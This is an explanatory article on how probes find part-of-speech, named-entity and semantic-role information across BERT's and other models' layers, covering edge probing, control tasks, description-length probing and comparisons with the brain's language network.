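# Part-of-speech, named-entity and semantic-role features across the layers of language models, compared with the brain's language regions

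## Which linguistic features, model layers and brain regions are being compared?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that process text in successive steps called layers. Since 2018, researchers have looked in those layers for linguistic information, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a name belongs to a person or a city, and who did what to whom. Others have compared the same layers with brain recordings from people reading or listening. Together, the two lines of work suggest the appealing idea that a model moves from simple grammar in its early layers to meaning in its later ones, and that the brain does much the same.

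### Three features of one sentence

Take the sentence "The director brought the equipment to Toronto". A linguist could label it like this:

| Word | Part of speech | Named entity | Semantic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | none | agent |
| director | noun | none | agent |
| brought | verb | none | (the event itself) |
| the | determiner | none | patient |
| equipment | noun | none | patient |
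| to | preposition | none | destination |
| Toronto | proper noun | geopolitical entity | destination |

A part of speech is the grammatical class of a word. The textbook chapter *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines these classes by how a word combines with its neighbours and which endings it takes, and only loosely by its meaning. A named entity is a phrase that names something such as a person, place or organisation, and it is labelled with its type. Many label sets also include dates and sums of money. "The director" gets no entity label because it describes someone without naming them. A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event, such as agent (who did it) or patient (who or what underwent it). *Semantic Role Labeling* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2015) summarises the task of assigning these roles as the question "Who did what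 to whom".

Part-of-speech labels seem to need the least context, named-entity labels more, and semantic-role labels the most. "Equipment" is a noun in almost any sentence. Jurafsky and Martin report that about 85% of the distinct words in two standard English collections have only one part of speech. They also report that a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most common part of speech is right about 92% of the time, compared with roughly 97% for the best systems and for people. "Toronto" is harder to label because it can mean the city, its government or one of its sports teams. Semantic roles are harder still because a role is a relation between a phrase and a verb. If "The director brought the equipment to Toronto" becomes "The equipment brought the director to Toronto", every word keeps its part of speech and "Toronto" keeps its entity label, but the agent and patient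 change places.

The ordering is only rough, though. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) measured how much context helps with each label. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors, first on vectors for words in isolation and then on vectors from the whole of BERT-large, a Google model. The scores below are F1, which has a maximum of 100 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

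| Label | Words alone | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Named entity | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic role | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |

Semantic roles depend on context most, as expected. Unexpectedly, entities depend on it less than parts of speech do. This is probably due in part to the task design, because the researchers gave the probe the boundaries of each name and it only had to choose the type. But parts of speech are also harder to identify than they look. Some words are ambiguous, such as "back", which can belong to six classes. There are few such words, but they are common enough to make up more than half of running text.

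In individual sentences, the dependence can be reversed. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tracked their probes' predictions across BERT's layers for "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the lower layers, the best guess for "toronto" was a geopolitical entity. It changed to an organisation, the team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, so the role came before the correct entity type. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date, and later as part of a television network's name. Tenney and colleagues chose these sentences for their ambiguity, so the examples show that such reversals happen but give little evidence of how often.

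### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens per word depends on the language and the splitting program. Using one multilingual program, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) counted an average of 1.4 tokens per word for English and 2.4 for Chinese in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*. Each token then gets a static embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every context. These embeddings form layer 0, where "Toronto" has the same embedding whether it means the city or the team.

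Each later layer takes the vectors from the layer below and mixes into each token's vector some information from the vectors of other tokens, an operation called attention. The layer then passes each result through its own small network. The output is a new vector for each token, called a hidden state and written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for token $i$ at layer $\ell$. BERT-large has 24 layers, so it produces 25 vectors per token counting layer 0, and each vector holds 1,024 numbers. If each word in the seven-word sentence about the director is one token, the model produces 175 vectors for the sentence. Both the probes and the comparisons with the brain use these vectors.

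Models differ in which tokens a hidden state can draw on. Google trained BERT to fill in masked words from the text on both sides, so from layer 1 onwards the vector for "director" can contain information about "brought". OpenAI trained GPT and Meta trained Llama to predict the next word, and in these models a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The text up to "director" doesn't show whether the director will bring something or receive it, so information about the role can enter only at "brought" or later.

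Whether a model can use later words matters less for probing than for the comparison with people, who hear words in order and cannot use words they haven't heard yet. A probe for semantic roles usually gets the vectors of both the verb and the phrase. In tests by Tenney and colleagues, the 12-layer GPT scored 89.7 on semantic roles and the 12-layer BERT scored 91.3, though the two models were also trained on different text.

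Models also differ in depth. Among those that Guo and colleagues compared, multilingual BERT has 12 layers, GPT-2 Medium has 24 and Llama 2 has 32. Layer 10 is near the top of multilingual BERT but in the lower third of Llama 2, so comparisons between models generally need to use relative depth.

### The classical pipeline

The expected order of the features comes from software engineering. Developers used to build language-processing systems as chains of separate programs. A tagger assigned parts of speech, a parser used the tags to work out the grammatical structure, and further programs labelled names, assigned semantic roles and decided which phrases referred to the same thing (coreference). This order helped because a parser works better when the nouns are already tagged, and a role labeller works better when the subject of the verb is already identified.

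The traditional NLP pipeline is still a fairly loose convention. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn call the idea of a single traditional pipeline a naïve view of the field's history. Machine translation pioneers discussed separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they wanted each stage to pass ambiguities on rather than settle them early. A stricter pipeline took hold only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, influenced by formal logic and by psychological theories that divided sentence processing into modules. Its proponents almost immediately began to describe it as a convenient abstraction.

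Sources also order the steps differently. Tenney, Das and Pavlick list named entities after parsing. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, cover named entities with parts of speech before parsing, and semantic roles and coreference after it. No known law of language requires a model or a brain to follow either order.

### The language network

The brain comparison mainly involves the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left in most people, that respond selectively to language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review the evidence for this network in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*. The areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and their response to language is at least twice as strong as their response to anything else the reviewed studies tested, including music,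 arithmetic and faces. Extensive damage to these areas causes lasting aphasia, a loss of the ability to understand or produce language.

The language network is in roughly the same place from person to person, but its exact borders vary, and neighbouring areas do quite different jobs, such as articulation or general problem-solving. Averaging many brains at the same coordinates therefore mixes language areas with their neighbours. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combines scans from more than 800 people into a map of where the network is likely to be. A more exact method is to locate the network in each participant with a short test called a localizer.

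In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had people in a scanner read 12-word sentences, one word every 400 milliseconds, and lists of pronounceable nonwords such as "gowled" and "chovying". They defined each person's language network as the voxels (small blocks of brain volume) that responded more to the sentences than to the nonwords. They tried six versions of the test on 52 people, with tasks ranging from pressing a button to judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and all six picked out the same voxels in a given person.

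The network can also be found without a language test. Stanford University's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) describes a study in which Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people. They grouped regions whose activity rose and fell together, and found a very similar network in each person even after discarding all data from language tasks.

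*Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues in the same journal, disputes that language sits in a small, static set of regions. The Stanford result is strong evidence that the network is a stable unit, but it does not rule out contributions from other parts of the brain, which a study that measures only the network would miss.

The brain's language areas respond similarly to one another, which makes it hard to match particular model layers to particular regions. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, each area responds more to real words than to nonwords and more to sentences than to lists of words, so each is sensitive to both word meaning and syntax. Across 1,000 varied sentences, the responses of any two areas had a correlation between 0.47 and 0.77. There seems to be no grammar area that sends its output to a separate area for meaning.

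Processing stages are clearer outside the language network. Areas that perceive speech sounds and letter strings feed into the network and are insensitive to meaning, while other systems use its output to follow a story. Within the network, electrode recordings suggest that some groups of neurons respond to single words and others to stretches of several words, but these groups are scattered across all the areas. If the network handles features in some order, that order is more likely to appear over time, or between intermingled groups of neurons, than from one area to the next.

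### What brain recordings can resolve

Whether a study could detect such an order depends on its recording method. People can recognise and categorise a written word, and press a button to say so, within about half a second, as *Only time will tell*, a paper on timing in research on meaning, points out. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and human brain*, compare the main techniques:

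| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | changes in blood oxygen | millimetres | seconds | the signal peaks 6 to 8 seconds after the neural activity |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | magnetic fields outside the head | millimetres to centimetres | milliseconds | uncertain location; largely misses some orientations of current |
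| ECoG (electrocorticography) | voltage on the surface of the brain | millimetres | under a millisecond | needs surgery, so only patients, and only where the electrodes lie |

fMRI has coarse timing. Gao and colleagues took one image of the brain every two seconds, while a new word appeared every 0.4 seconds, so five words went by per image. The 12-word sentence was over before the blood response to its first word had peaked. Researchers can use fMRI to find where in the brain a layer's hidden states predict activity, but not to tell whether the brain registers that "director" is a noun a tenth of a second before it registers that the director is the agent. That requires MEG or ECoG, and ECoG is limited to a handful of patients whose electrodes sit where their surgeons needed them.

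### Two claims to test

The idea that models and brains climb the same ladder contains two separate claims.

The layer-order claim, which is only about models, is that features become readable in a fixed order as depth increases: part of speech, then syntax, then named entities, then semantic roles. Tenney and colleagues proposed it for BERT in 2019. The order is an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it.

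The brain-correspondence claim holds that shallow layers best match brain areas close to perception, or activity soon after a word, and that deeper layers match higher-level areas or later activity. Researchers test it with encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain activity from a language model's hidden states. Testing the claim about regions requires different recordings from testing the claim about timing, and one could be true while the other is false.

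The layer-order claim could hold even if the brain has no corresponding order. BERT might make parts of speech available in much earlier layers than semantic roles, while every area of the brain's language network processes both at once, as the evidence from Fedorenko and colleagues roughly suggests. Model and brain could also match well without sharing an order, if the same middle layer best predicted activity in every region at every moment. Guo and colleagues describe a common finding that a model's middle layers predict brain activity best.

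Guo and colleagues also distinguish whether a model's features predict brain activity from whether the brain uses the same algorithm. Encoding models test only whether the features predict the activity. Even if the layers matched brain activity in the right order, the brain might not identify "director" as the agent through anything like the steps a transformer takes.

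## How do researchers find the layer at which a feature can be read?

Researchers train a probe to predict a label from the hidden states of one or more layers, and look for the layer at which its predictions become good. Choosing that layer from the scores is harder than training the probe, because there are several ways to do it and they can give different answers for the same model. A high score can also come from the words themselves, or from what the probe learned during its own training, so it means little without a baseline.

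### Edge probing

Tenney and colleagues designed a procedure called edge probing to test very different features in the same way. It treats every label as belonging either to one stretch of words, called a span, or to a link between two spans. With the sentence about the director, it works like this:

1. Run the sentence through the model and keep the hidden states. The model stays frozen, so training the probe can't rearrange what the model has learned.
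2. Take only the vectors inside the span or spans that the label concerns. A part of speech needs one word ("equipment") and a named entity needs the whole name ("Toronto"). A semantic role needs two spans, the verb ("brought") and the phrase ("The director").
3. Combine the vectors within each span into one, using a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.
4. Feed the result into a small neural network that gives a probability for each possible label.
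5. Train the probe on labelled sentences, then score it on sentences it was not trained on.

Step 2 is important because it gives the probe only the vectors inside the spans. When the probe labels "Toronto" as a place or a team, any clue from the rest of the sentence must already be in the vector for "Toronto". A probe with access to every word could infer the label from the other words, even if the vector for "Toronto" didn't contain those clues.

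The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's labels that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the right labels that it found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 give an F1 of about 0.85. The researchers supply the spans, so these scores are not comparable with those of a system that has to find the names and phrases first.

### Single-layer and cumulative probes

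Researchers can train a separate probe on each layer and see where the score peaks. In their work on BERT, Tenney and colleagues identified two problems with this method. Information about a phrase may be spread over several layers, so that no single layer is enough, and higher layers may lose information that lower ones had. The peak shows where a feature is easiest to read, which may be well above the layer where it first became readable.

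They therefore let the probe draw on many layers at once. For each task, such as labelling semantic roles, the probe replaces the separate hidden states of token $i$ with one mixture, $m_i$:

$$m_i = \gamma\,\bigl(s_0 h_i^{(0)} + s_1 h_i^{(1)} + \dots + s_L h_i^{(L)}\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\gamma$ is an overall scale, and $s_0$ to $s_L$ are the mixing weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them along with everything else. Their centre of gravity is the average layer that the probe draws on:

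$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The other measure uses a series of cumulative probes. Probe $P_0$ can use only layer 0, $P_1$ can use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to $P_L$, which can use them all. The differential score is the improvement from adding one more layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{score}(P_\ell) - \text{score}(P_{\ell-1})$$

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these improvements:

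$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Both sums start at layer 1, so they leave out whatever the probe could already label correctly from the static embeddings. They also leave out whatever it still gets wrong when it can use every layer.

Take an invented model with four layers:

| Layer | Cumulative score | Differential score | Mixing weight |
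|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The improvements add up to 0.35, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1(0.20) + 2(0.10) + 3(0.04) + 4(0.01)}{0.35} = \frac{0.56}{0.35} = 1.6$$

The centre of gravity is

$$0(0.05) + 1(0.10) + 2(0.25) + 3(0.40) + 4(0.20) = 2.6$$

The two numbers are a full layer apart, in a model with only four, because they measure different things. The expected layer depends on how much context the probe needs to get an example right, and most examples are easy. A word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, and one layer may be enough to capture that. The mixing weights reflect which layers are most useful when the probe can use all of them. Layer 3 adds only 0.04 to the score, but the probe gives it the most weight, perhaps because it represents the easy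 cases more clearly as well as some of the hard ones. Tenney and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT-large, where most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 and most of the weight fell on layers 9 to 20.

Both averages can also mislead. If the invented model had equal weights of 0.20 on all five rows, its centre of gravity would be 2.0, the same as for a probe that used only layer 2. Tenney and colleagues therefore also reported how far the weights were from uniform. The weights multiply the raw vectors, so a layer whose vectors have larger values contributes more at the same weight. Adding a layer can also interfere with the probe and lower its score, as the last one or two layers of BERT sometimes did, which makes the differential score negative.

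### What a high score must be compared with

The simplest comparison is with layer 0, where the model has not yet used any context. BERT reaches most of its high part-of-speech score there, so the score for the whole model is much weaker evidence about the later layers than it seems.

A stricter comparison is with an untrained model. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used ELMo, an older model with a layer of static embeddings and two recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word in both directions. They kept the trained layer 0 and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. The table gives the accuracy of their probes in percent:

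| Label | Layer 0 | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Semantic role | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar, but it still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use that information. Random weights gave about two thirds of the improvement over layer 0 for parts of speech, but less than a third for semantic roles. A higher score at layer 1 than at layer 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned parts of speech, but considerably better evidence that it has learned semantic roles.

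The third comparison tests the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Equipment" might always be a preposition. No model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as

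$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe, which only weighs and adds up the numbers in a vector, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

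The best layer also depended on whether the probe was judged by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on real tags at layer 1 than at layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher at layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the vectors at layer 1, and that the probe was using it as a shortcut to predict the tag.

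Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied one to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. But selectivity is a doubtful way to rank layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probed model was random too, so that accuracy depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe. Word identity is also legitimate evidence for a tag, since most words have only one, yet a layer loses selectivity when it makes word identity easy to read.

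### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its score, as well as the score itself. Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to send it, which can be counted in two ways.

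The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Weights that need little precision are cheap, so a simple rule costs less than a complicated one. The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, $n$ examples and blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

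$$\text{online code length} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} C_b$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the labels of the first block, which are not compressed. In Voita and Titov's experiments, this block was 0.1% of the data. $C_b$ is the number of bits needed to send the labels of block $b$. It is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over those labels, where $p$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. A feature that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code.

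They tested the method on ELMo with real and random part-of-speech tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, from the online code:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

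At layer 0, which holds ELMo's static embeddings, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code lengths show that it needed far more effort to learn the random tags. Accuracy alone would suggest that these embeddings encode random tags better than grammar. Code length was also more stable across random seeds. It ranked layer 1 above layer 2 every time, while accuracy ranked layer 1 higher with one seed and lower with another.

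This reverses the ranking by selectivity. Code length is the better guide because it measures how hard the real tags are to learn and doesn't penalise a layer for keeping word identity. But it can't clearly rank every pair of layers. For named entities, the variational code was slightly shorter at layer 1 (27 against 30), while the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

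### Can a layer add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If a probe is meant to measure how much information hidden states carry about a label, the natural quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $T$ and a sentence $S$, a theorem called the data-processing inequality says that

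$$I(T; f(S)) \le I(T; S)$$

for any function $f$. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about semantic roles than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, provided that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, because one could then recover the sentence from the vectors in principle. On this view every layer of BERT carries exactly as much information about roles as the raw text, and it makes no sense to ask which layer carries the most.

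Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that a weak probe can only underestimate the information in the hidden states, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. In their view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and hidden states that encode the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static embeddings, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. BERT scored higher in only five. In Turkish it appeared to carry 0.13 bits less information than fastText, which the theory rules out. The information was there, but the probes couldn't learn to extract it from about 38,000 training words. The researchers acknowledged that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urged others to define ease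 of extraction properly.

A definition already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of an intercepted message in code. It carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, but only the decoded text is of any use to someone who can't break the code. They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

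$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss, $-\log f[x](y)$, that any predictor $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information and the objection still applies. But if $\mathcal{V}$ is limited, computation can increase usable information, so one layer can have more of it than the layer below.

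This reply seems right, but it means that a claim about the layer at which semantic roles can be read is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe, because a linear probe and a large network may give different layers. The reply also leaves open whether the model's later layers use the information, which takes a different kind of experiment to test.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used the same theory to revisit the question of ELMo's two layers. They pointed out that a later layer can add useful information and still score below layer 0, so subtracting the layer 0 score would hide what it added. This could happen if the later layer held only the parts of speech that depend on context, such as whether "back" is a noun or a verb, and had lost the ones that are obvious from the word itself. They therefore gave the probe layer 0 together with the later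 layer, and subtracted the score for layer 0 alone.

With plain subtraction, layer 1 of ELMo had 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond layer 0, and layer 2 had 0.16. Conditional probing narrowed the gap, with figures of 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Most of what faded was already available at layer 0, and the information that came from context remained usable in much deeper layers. The results for named entities did not change. Comparing the two features without conditional probing will therefore make parts of speech look more confined to the early layers than they are.

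Researchers can also compare layers without training a probe on labels. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a simple statistical model to each layer's vectors for ordinary text and measured how unusual the vectors for faulty sentences were. Grammatical errors stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning did.

### How much can be decoded from static embeddings?

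In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama 2, and they took this as evidence that the model represents the real world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) showed how much a probe can find before a model processes any context. He repeated the test on their 39,585 places and 37,539 figures, but replaced the hidden states with the average of the static embeddings of the words in each name.

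The static embeddings predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached about 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the names of places in one region tend to appear alongside mentions of the same languages, institutions and weather, so a probe can use those associations to estimate a rough location.

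Part of Llama's advantage came from identifying which person or place a name referred to. Barenholtz tested static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which settle that in advance, and got an $R^2$ of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same names, Llama 2 reached about 0.90 and 0.82. Much of the rest was coarse sorting, since knowing only a place's country would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Static vectors therefore account for a large part of the result, but Llama 2 was still far more precise, with a median error of about 760 kilometres against 2,450 for the article vectors.

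Barenholtz also found that layer 0 can be a misleading baseline. Most names are several tokens long, and the probes used only the last one, which at layer 0 represents a fragment of the name. Averaging Llama's layer 0 vectors over the whole name raised the $R^2$ for year of death from 0.31 to 0.52. Much of the apparent gain from later layers, if measured from the last token alone, would have come from the name's other tokens becoming available.

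Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every probe score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is what simple properties of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict at best. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone gave a floor of 0.61, as good as the static embeddings. The published Llama 2 probes covered 63% to 77% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so the borough names and numbers in the text could explain the whole result.

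## In what order do the features appear in BERT?

The idea that deeper layers handle more complex linguistic features is slightly older than BERT. In 2018, Matthew Peters and colleagues reported that ELMo's first recurrent layer was better for predicting parts of speech, and its second for distinguishing word senses. The same year, they found a similar layout in all the kinds of network they compared, with information about word forms in the static embeddings, local grammar in the lower layers and longer-range meaning in the upper ones.

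### Ten sentence-level tasks

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) looked for the same layout in the 12-layer BERT-base in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They trained a separate probe on each layer for ten tasks, using only the vector of the special token that BERT adds to the start of every text as a summary.

| What the probe predicts | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there |
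|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | surface | 3 | 96.2% |
| Which word from a list it contains | surface | 4 | 69.8% |
| Depth of its grammatical tree | syntax | 6 | 41.3% |
| Sequence of its largest phrases | syntax | 7 | 84.1% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | syntax | 9 | 87.0% |
| Singular or plural subject | semantics | 6 | 88.1% |
| Singular or plural object | semantics | 7 | 82.2% |
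| Tense | semantics | 9 | 90.0% |
| Whether two joined clauses have changed places | semantics | 9 | 78.7% |
| Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | semantics | 12 | 65.2% |

They concluded that BERT holds surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The table supports only the claim that surface features come first. Four of the five semantic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, the same range as all three syntactic tasks. Niu and colleagues reanalysed these results in 2022, using Kendall's τ to measure how well the best layers fit the proposed order. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks.

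The best layer is also an unreliable measure. Accuracy on tense stayed between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 5 to layer 12, so a slightly different run could have moved the peak by several layers. A reviewer also pointed out to Niu and colleagues that tense and number are arguably grammar rather than meaning, and they agreed.

None of the ten tasks tests word classes, names or roles, but another experiment by Jawahar and colleagues is relevant to all three. They masked the verb in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and trained probes to predict whether it was singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, accuracy was already 94.4% at layer 4 and rose only to 95.7% at layer 8. With one such noun, like "cabinet", accuracy rose from 53.0% at layer 4 to 75.7% at layer 8. With three or four, accuracy was highest at layer 9.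 So the same grammatical feature can seem to belong to layer 4 or layer 8, depending on how hard the test sentences are.

### The eight tasks of Tenney, Das and Pavlick

Tenney and colleagues tested the features themselves in the same year. They ran edge probes on eight tasks and summarised each by its expected layer (where extra layers improve the score) and its centre of gravity (which layers the probe weights most). These are the results for the 24-layer BERT-large:

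| Task | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.5 | 96.7 | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents (the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase) | 73.6 | 87.0 | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies (the grammatical link between two words, such as verb and subject) | 85.6 | 95.5 | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Named entities | 90.6 | 96.1 | 4.64 | 13.16 |
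| Semantic roles | 81.3 | 91.4 | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) | 80.5 | 91.9 | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of the event) | 77.7 | 83.7 | 9.93 | 12.72 |
| Relations (how two nouns are connected, such as cause and effect) | 60.7 | 84.2 | 9.40 | 12.83 |

In their abstract, Tenney and colleagues give the order as part of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The expected layers fit this order if parsing means constituents, which come before entities, but not if it means dependencies, which come after them. Another version of the abstract, which Google posted before publication, lists part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, but not entities.

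The centres of gravity show a less clear order. Constituents, entities, semantic roles and dependencies all fall between 13.0 and 13.8, with roles slightly before dependencies. Only part of speech and coreference are clearly separate from that group, with part of speech earlier and coreference later, as expected. Proto-roles and relations should come late because they concern meaning, but they fall near the middle of the network. Their probes probably spread weight over many layers, since perfectly even weights would give a centre of gravity of 12.0.

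The probe for named entities already scored 90.6 from the static embeddings, so the 24 layers together added only 5.5 points. Many of the remaining names became readable at layer 1, and a long tail of harder ones followed over the later layers. The expected layer of 4.64 is an average of that early jump and the tail, so it doesn't mean that BERT does anything special with names at layer 4 or 5.

The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth as in the larger model. This suggests that the order is not specific to one training run, although Google trained both models on the same text and in the same way.

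### Two sentences traced through the layers

Tenney and colleagues also gave the layers at which the labels changed for their two ambiguous sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the role probe's output was stable by layer 2 or 3, while the entity probe's label for "toronto" changed from place to team only between layers 3 and 7.

The order may be reversed here because the role of "toronto" is easier to identify than its entity type. A noun straight after an active verb is usually its object, whatever the noun means, but to recognise "toronto" as a team, the model has to connect it with "smoked" and "playoffs".

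In "China today blacked out a cnn interview", the part of speech of "today" changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and its entity type changed to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The role probe began to label "china today" as the agent only from layers 6 to 9. Early labels changed as more context came in, but in the order of the pipeline (part of speech, entity, role), which only the Toronto sentence reverses.

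The traces also don't show that one decision led to another. Tenney and colleagues trained the probes separately, and the entity probe never received the role probe's output. In the Toronto trace, the information needed to identify the role became readable first, but BERT may not have used the role to work out that "toronto" was a team.

### Part of speech in Dutch

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) ran edge probes on a Dutch model called BERTje and on multilingual BERT, both with 12 layers. They used Dutch text to test part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference, and found roughly the same order as Tenney and colleagues had found in English. De Vries and colleagues summarised that English order with entities before dependencies, which matches the expected layers Tenney and colleagues reported but not their abstract.

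For part of speech, the highest scores and the largest mixing weights fell in layers 5 to 9, around the middle of a 12-layer model. This fits the English results, in which the part-of-speech centre of gravity in BERT-large was also about halfway up. Part of speech ranks low in the order because of its expected layer, which reflects how soon the easy words become readable.

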